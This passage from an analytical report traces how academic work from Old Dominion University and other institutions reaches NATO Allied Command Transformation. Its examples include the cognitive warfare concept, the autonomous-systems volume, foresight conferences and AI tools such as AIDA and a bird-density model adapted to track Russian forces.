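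One of the four, Nathan Colvin, made the book's most specific proposal about online attacks. Under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, members consult when one feels threatened, and under Article 5 they treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Colvin argued that adversaries exploit the gap between the two with cyberattacks and attempts to manipulate public opinion. He suggested an "Article 4.5", under which a standing headquarters with its own forces could respond to such attacks continuously. He based his essay on the session's discussion and his own research, so readers cannot tell whether the participants supported the idea.

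ACT also used the book to explain its own plans. An essay by David Julazadeh and ACT's Vlasta Zekulic describes the five aims of the command's Warfare Development Agenda. One is "cognitive superiority", meaning a better understanding of the strategic environment than any adversary has. Another is the ability to command forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, using technology that connects them. The essay does not discuss AI, though AI could plausibly serve both aims. Julazadeh and Zekulic date the agenda to 2020, so in this case ACT was sharing its ideas with the academics.

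Zekulic told WHRO that the discussion would become a series of papers for NATO's Washington Summit, held from 9 to 11 July. The finished book probably came out too late to have much effect there. The university's catalogue dates Karp and Maass to March 2024, but some of the essays cite web pages consulted in June, and Old Dominion University reported that the book came out in July. Diplomats negotiate most of a summit's text in advance. ACT's staff had heard the discussion in March and could have passed on points from it sooner, but there is no public record that they did.

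After the summit, Maass said its most significant features were the attention to members' domestic politics and the involvement of partners such as Ukraine. Both had been themes of the conference, but he did not credit the conference with either. On the conference's closing day in March, before the book existed, NATO Allied Command Transformation predicted that the recommendations would be "instrumental" in shaping NATO's strategies and policies.

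### The university's AI and simulation research

Old Dominion has AI research that ACT might want. In 2026 it launched a National Security Institute to bring together its existing researchers in the field. WTKR's *Old Dominion University launches national security institute* reported at the launch that the university was still looking for the institute's first executive director.

Old Dominion University divides the institute's research into four areas, one of which combines AI with modelling and simulation. This area includes software that helps people make decisions, methods for evaluating systems, and "digital twins", computer models of real systems that researchers can experiment on safely. The other areas are autonomous and maritime systems; cyber security, sensing and communications; and advanced technology and human performance.

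Decision support and simulation are close to ACT's interests, since the command develops concepts through experiments and wargames. But the institute's description of its research areas does not mention NATO, and ACT does not name any research partner in its account of its academic outreach, so neither source documents a joint AI project. Because the institute is so new, this is little evidence of what it may do later.

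The university's older Virginia Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Center is another natural candidate for joint work. The university does not mention the centre in its accounts of the 2011 memorandum, the 2020 wargame or the 2024 conference, though the centre may still have worked with ACT.

Work that Old Dominion University does for the US Navy or another American agency is not work for ACT, even though the United States belongs to NATO. The agency sets its own requirements, and American rules on secrecy and exports may prevent it from sharing the results with the other 31 Allies. The university's location makes it easy to assume a connection with ACT, and the university promotes the institute partly on its closeness to the military bases, ports and shipyards of Hampton Roads. But much of that military presence is American, and the university works with it directly. For example, its graduate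 programme in international studies, which supplied students for the wargame and the conference, also has a partnership with the US Navy to teach strategic leadership.

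## Commissioned studies and how research reaches concepts and AI tools

ACT also commissions studies from outside experts. It seldom names these studies when it describes its concepts, although a dated text that later concepts could cite should be easier to trace than a conference discussion. The clearest case of research ending up in an ACT system came through someone on its own staff.

### OPEN papers and Study Days

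The Open Perspectives Exchange Network (OPEN) is part of ACT's Strategic Plans and Policy directorate, which also includes the branch that writes concepts. According to its website, OPEN Publications, an editorial board works with professors from "prominent universities", who write papers for NATO. The papers are unclassified and draw on open sources. NATO owns the rights, but the papers are "not formal NATO documents" and do not represent its positions.

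According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *OPEN Study Days Conference* (2023), OPEN aims for "alternative, disruptive and even provocative views". The disclaimer suits that aim because an author can be more provocative in a paper that commits none of the 32 governments. But publication does not show whether ACT agreed with a paper or acted on it. ACT does not explain how the board picks its topics, or whether anyone on the staff has to respond.

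AI is a small part of OPEN's output. OPEN lists more than fifty papers since 2017. Many concern Africa and the Middle East, and only one has artificial intelligence in its title. That paper, from 2022, covers what AI offers to the command and control of air forces. A few others deal with related subjects, such as the digital transformation of armed forces (2023) and the metaverse as a training tool for air commanders (2024).

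In late 2017, ACT started a study of AI in air planning and training, according to *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre. The German Air Force led the study, with support from ACT. The armed forces had thus raised the subject about five years before the 2022 OPEN paper, though that paper may have refined ACT's thinking. The centre argues that AI could reduce the manpower needed for training. Exercises need many people to watch what trainees do and correct them, and software that took over part of this supervision would free some of those people for other work.

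OPEN also holds conferences called Study Days. The one in Naples on 7–9 November 2023 was about the use of AI in the Middle East and North Africa. ACT ran it with the NATO Strategic Direction-South Hub, which works on the regions to NATO's south. Earlier events in the series had covered climate change, energy security and space. Experts from inside and outside NATO discussed the medium to long term, and ACT hoped that AI would drive economic growth and cooperation in the region and limit conflicts. ACT did not name any speakers or universities or give any conclusions in its account, which is dated the last day of the conference. Because the conference was about AI's possible effects on a neighbouring region, it was more relevant to ACT's foresight than to any software ACT might build.

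A 2023 paper on NATO enlargement is more typical of OPEN. Richard Maass of Old Dominion wrote it with two graduate students, Paul Pepi and Jared Sykes. According to his university web page, *NATO*, they assessed how the enlargements since the Cold War had affected the Alliance's resilience and how possible new members, including Finland and Sweden, would affect it. Both countries have since joined, but the paper did not bring that about, because NATO had already invited them in June 2022.

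### The volume on autonomous systems

ACT's most substantial publication on a technology close to AI is *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 book edited by Williams and Scharre. It grew out of a programme that 19 countries, NATO and the European Union ran in 2013–14, in which ACT led the work on autonomy. The same project produced a shorter guide for officials, Kuptel and Williams's *Policy Guidance Autonomy in Defence Systems*. Andrew Williams was ACT's lead analyst on the project, so the command strongly influenced the choice of questions.

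The unpaid contributors included a professor of cognitive science from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, doctoral students in law at Yale and Amsterdam, and a philosopher from the US military academy at West Point. Others came from the RAND Corporation, Canada's defence research agency and a software company. Outside reviewers checked the contributors' drafts.

Paul Scharre and Williams argued that truly autonomous systems do not exist outside science fiction. They treated autonomy as a capability that a system has within a wider arrangement of organisations, policies and human control. Mark Roorda, one of the doctoral students, applied this view to NATO's targeting process. He thought people could keep control of a weapon with autonomous functions because, at each stage of the process, they settle the relevant legal, ethical and operational questions before deploying it. His argument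 is strongest for a weapon that strikes soon after launch, because the longer a weapon searches for targets by itself, the more the situation can differ from what the planners assumed.

Other chapters were about design and testing. Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez found that more autonomy is often not better, and that many tasks need a mixture of machine and human control. Tom Keeley proposed auditing a system by tracing its internal algorithms. This is practical for software that follows explicit rules, but much harder for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Andreas Tolk made a suggestion that has aged better: because a simulated agent and a real robot can run the same algorithm, developers can put the robot's software through a mission in simulation first. They can then see it fail without understanding every internal step, provided the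 simulation resembles the real mission closely enough.

### Three grades of evidence

The strongest public evidence that a study influenced ACT is a mention of it in a concept document or by a commander. The evidence is weaker when ACT says that academics took part in some work but not what they contributed. The weakest evidence is a resemblance between an academic's proposal and something NATO did later.

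The only sign that the autonomy volume influenced NATO is its resemblance to the alliance's later plan for autonomous systems. In that plan, NATO wants "clear pathways" for using them in line with international law and its principles of responsible use. The book's lawyers and ethicists had similar concerns, but by then so did many governments and campaigners. There is better evidence of influence for the series' first volume, about assessing military operations. In the preface to the autonomy book, Brigadier General Henrik Sommer of ACT wrote that the first volume was required reading on several courses and had recently influenced American doctrine. He named both the book and the field of doctrine, but he was promoting the series and did not identify any passage that had changed.

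General Lanata's foreword to *NATO-Mation*, the NATO Defense College study by Gilli and colleagues, is strong evidence that research on AI reached ACT's leadership, because he discussed the study by name while serving as SACT. He presented ACT's innovation motto, which begins "Start Small, Think Big", as a concrete version of the study's "3S" strategy. He also borrowed the study's phrase "protected and nurtured" to describe how ACT's Innovation Branch treated its innovators. The branch's Innovation Hub, he wrote, now had an Open Innovation Lab, which was exploring how AI could search public data for information on risks in a target area.

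Although Lanata named the study, he described the branch and the lab as steps ACT had taken over the previous two years, before the study appeared. Its publication therefore could not have prompted them.

ACT's "AI champion" post resembles one proposed by a working group at the 2020 Academic Conference, but ACT does not trace the post to the conference. Major General Olivier Pernaudet now holds the title, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). Both roles are about adopting AI, and Pernaudet describes ACT's focus as moving analytics "quickly from concept to capability". These similarities are weak evidence of a link, because many organisations call a senior sponsor of a new technology a champion. A document setting up the post that cited the 2021 volume would be much better evidence.

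### The foresight conferences

Academics take part in ACT's foresight conferences, but it is hard to trace what happens to their contributions afterward. The conferences support two recurring products: the Strategic Foresight Analysis, which studies long-term trends, and the Future Operating Environment, which covers the conditions in which forces will have to fight.

More than 220 people attended the 2025 conference at the NATO Defense College in Rome from 7 to 9 October. NATO Allied Command Transformation's report on the event lists Regina Karp of Old Dominion as moderator of a panel on how Russia and China see the future, with Oriana Mastro of Stanford among the speakers. Olivier Schmitt, an academic, helped lead a session on how NATO could keep an advantage over decades. None of the nine breakout sessions was about AI, but it came up in the notes on a session about science fiction. Participants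 in that session thought novels and films often raise questions, such as trust between people and machines, before official studies do.

The session closest to real decisions, on how to apply trends to force design choices and the NATO Defence Planning Process, was classified. The listed speakers were an ACT general, NATO's chief scientist and the head of futures at the British defence ministry. ACT withheld the notes, so outsiders cannot check whether officials who had heard Mastro or Schmitt used their ideas in the session.

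AI had its own breakout session at the June 2026 conference in Berlin, as did subjects such as energy and biotechnology. NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) says it now uses the two foresight products with a Future Force Study to work out what trends mean for forces and capabilities. Ideas raised in a seminar could plausibly lead to a purchase through this process. ACT reports that academics attended the conference, but does not link any of them to a proposal about AI.

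OPEN papers sometimes take up subjects from earlier conferences. The Rome meeting had a session on "weak signals", small early signs of a large change, and OPEN's list for 2026 includes two papers on them, one about finding them with data science. This order suggests that ACT often commissions academics to develop an interest it already has.

### From the cognitive warfare study to the concept

Cognitive warfare is the best case for tracing the path from a study towards a concept, because the study and several accounts of the concept are public. François du Cluzel (2020) wrote the study for the Innovation Hub between June and November 2020. ACT sponsored it, but according to a disclaimer, it reflects discussions on the Hub's forums, not the views of the command. One aim of the study was to give SACT arguments for or against treating the human mind as an operational domain, NATO's term for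 areas of military activity such as land or cyberspace.

Du Cluzel distinguished cognitive warfare from information warfare, which tries to control the flow of information. Cognitive warfare, he argued, targets the way people think more than what they think, and aims to destroy trust. Unlike the targets of older propaganda, its targets take part, mostly without noticing. They spread the material themselves, and attackers can use the data they leave online to learn what is likely to move them. His main example was Cambridge Analytica, a company that profiled voters for personalised political advertising. He expected AI to make such manipulation much more powerful and to let people with no technical training distort information.

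He concluded that NATO should recognise a sixth domain, the "Human Domain", because actions in the other five all aim to affect people. But if they all share that aim, affecting people may be the purpose of every domain rather than a separate one. His Cambridge Analytica example is also weaker than he suggested, because a company's ability to profile voters does not show that its advertisements changed their minds.

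Universities had a more visible part in the follow-up. On 21 June 2021, the Hub and ENSC, an engineering school in Bordeaux, held what they called the first NATO scientific meeting on the subject. NATO's Science and Technology Organization published the proceedings as *Cognitive Warfare* (Claverie, Prébot and colleagues, 2022), which du Cluzel co-edited. Earlier in June 2021, the Hub had run a workshop on cognition. The report (NATO Innovation Hub, 2021) has sections on decision-making tools and on human considerations when commanders use AI.

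ACT started work on its Cognitive Warfare Concept in 2021, according to Commander Cornelis van der Klaauw's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) in The Three Swords, the journal of ACT's Joint Warfare Centre. In 2022, ACT held three research workshops to define the problem, generate solutions and develop them. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Workshop* (2022) reports a total attendance of 167 people from 20 member countries, NATO's commands, centres of excellence and science organisation, and industry, but does not mention universities. ACT then planned an experiment to assess the initial concept and inform the final version (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023).

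NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (July 2024) credits "direct contribution" from more than 20 member countries, NATO commands, academia and industry. This is evidence that academics took part, but ACT names no academic or study and does not say which ideas came from whom.

The concept and du Cluzel's study both deal with attacks that stay below the level of open war and use new technology to exploit divisions in society. Van der Klaauw wrote that such attacks affect "not what we think but how we think", which is close to du Cluzel's wording. But du Cluzel footnoted his version, so the phrase may already have been in use.

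ACT did not adopt his main recommendation. In 2022 and 2024 it wrote of a cognitive "dimension", and Vandier's *Cognitive Warfare* (2025) still listed the usual five domains. In *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2025), however, Krewson, who describes herself as the concept's architect, wrote that NATO must treat the cognitive threat "as a contested domain in its own right". Spain and Poland have already established such a domain in their armed forces, according to *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal.

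The study probably helped to put the subject on ACT's agenda. It came from one of ACT's units, raised the question for SACT, and appeared the year before work on the concept began. But neither of ACT's accounts from 2022 and 2024 mentions it, and the two sources in Vandier's notes are outside commentaries. The clearest citation comes from outside ACT, in a 2026 paper from NATO's cyber defence centre. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* reports that the paper quotes du Cluzel's remark that cognitive warfare is "potentially endless".

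AI has become more important to the concept over time. The definition van der Klaauw quoted in 2023 covered "individual and group cognition", while Krewson's covers human and machine cognition. ACT's Concept Development Branch writes in the Joint Warfare Centre's *The Three Swords* (2025) that people make some military decisions alone, machines make others, and most now involve both. An enemy can therefore mislead the commander or corrupt the data the machine uses. If software recommends targets from reported positions, for example, false positions could produce a bad recommendation without anyone deceiving the officer directly. The Hub's workshop had discussed AI in command four years earlier, but again this is only a resemblance.

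### Research that arrives with the staff

ACT can also get research by employing the person who did it. Talia Beech, technical adviser to the AI Champion, had developed a model that estimated where endangered birds concentrate and how many there are. She says that when she and her colleagues looked at operational data, they saw that the method would transfer. The model now analyses Russian forces. It looks for patterns of movement in large numbers and does not track individuals.

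ACT is working with the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre to integrate the model into DELTA, the Ukrainian command and control system, which has more than 200,000 users. Analysts should then be able to see the density and direction of Russian activity. In its latest public account, dated 16 June 2026, ACT said the integration was still under way and the model was intended for "eventual use" at the front. The headline overstated the model's progress by saying that the AI "is supporting Ukraine".

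The link between research and system is unusually clear here because ACT names the original work, the person who adapted it and the system it is going into. Whether a university was involved is much less clear, because ACT calls the origin "civilian scientific research" and does not say where Beech did it.

ACT has not published figures on the model's accuracy. Beech says that "the science stayed the same", but birds do not try to mislead the people counting them, whereas ACT's own concept writers describe deception as a cornerstone of Russian military tradition. A model that works well on birds could therefore mistake a staged military movement for a real one, and only tests on military data with known answers would show how often it does so.

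Other staff combine research with work on ACT's subjects. Lieutenant Commander Guy Grantham of the Joint Warfare Centre is a NATO doctoral student in AI and automation and helps lead a team that builds software to replace paper-based office processes. ACT also employs Priscilla Nohle, a cognitive warfare researcher who was interviewed for the NATO Defense College's *The Mind as a Battlespace* (2026).

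NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) names no university partner for three of its AI tools: AI FELIX, AIDA and AI CLAIRE. AI FELIX handles correspondence, and ACT says it cut processing time by 80 percent after training on tens of thousands of documents. AIDA answers staff members' questions on NATO's classified network and cites the documents it used. AI CLAIRE helps the people who maintain NATO's standards and doctrine search by meaning instead of exact words. A university may have helped with any of these tools without ACT saying so, particularly where the work involved classified files.

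AIDA does depend on published academic research. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Researchers from Facebook, University College London and New York University introduced the method under that name in a 2020 paper, which anyone could read and use without a partnership.
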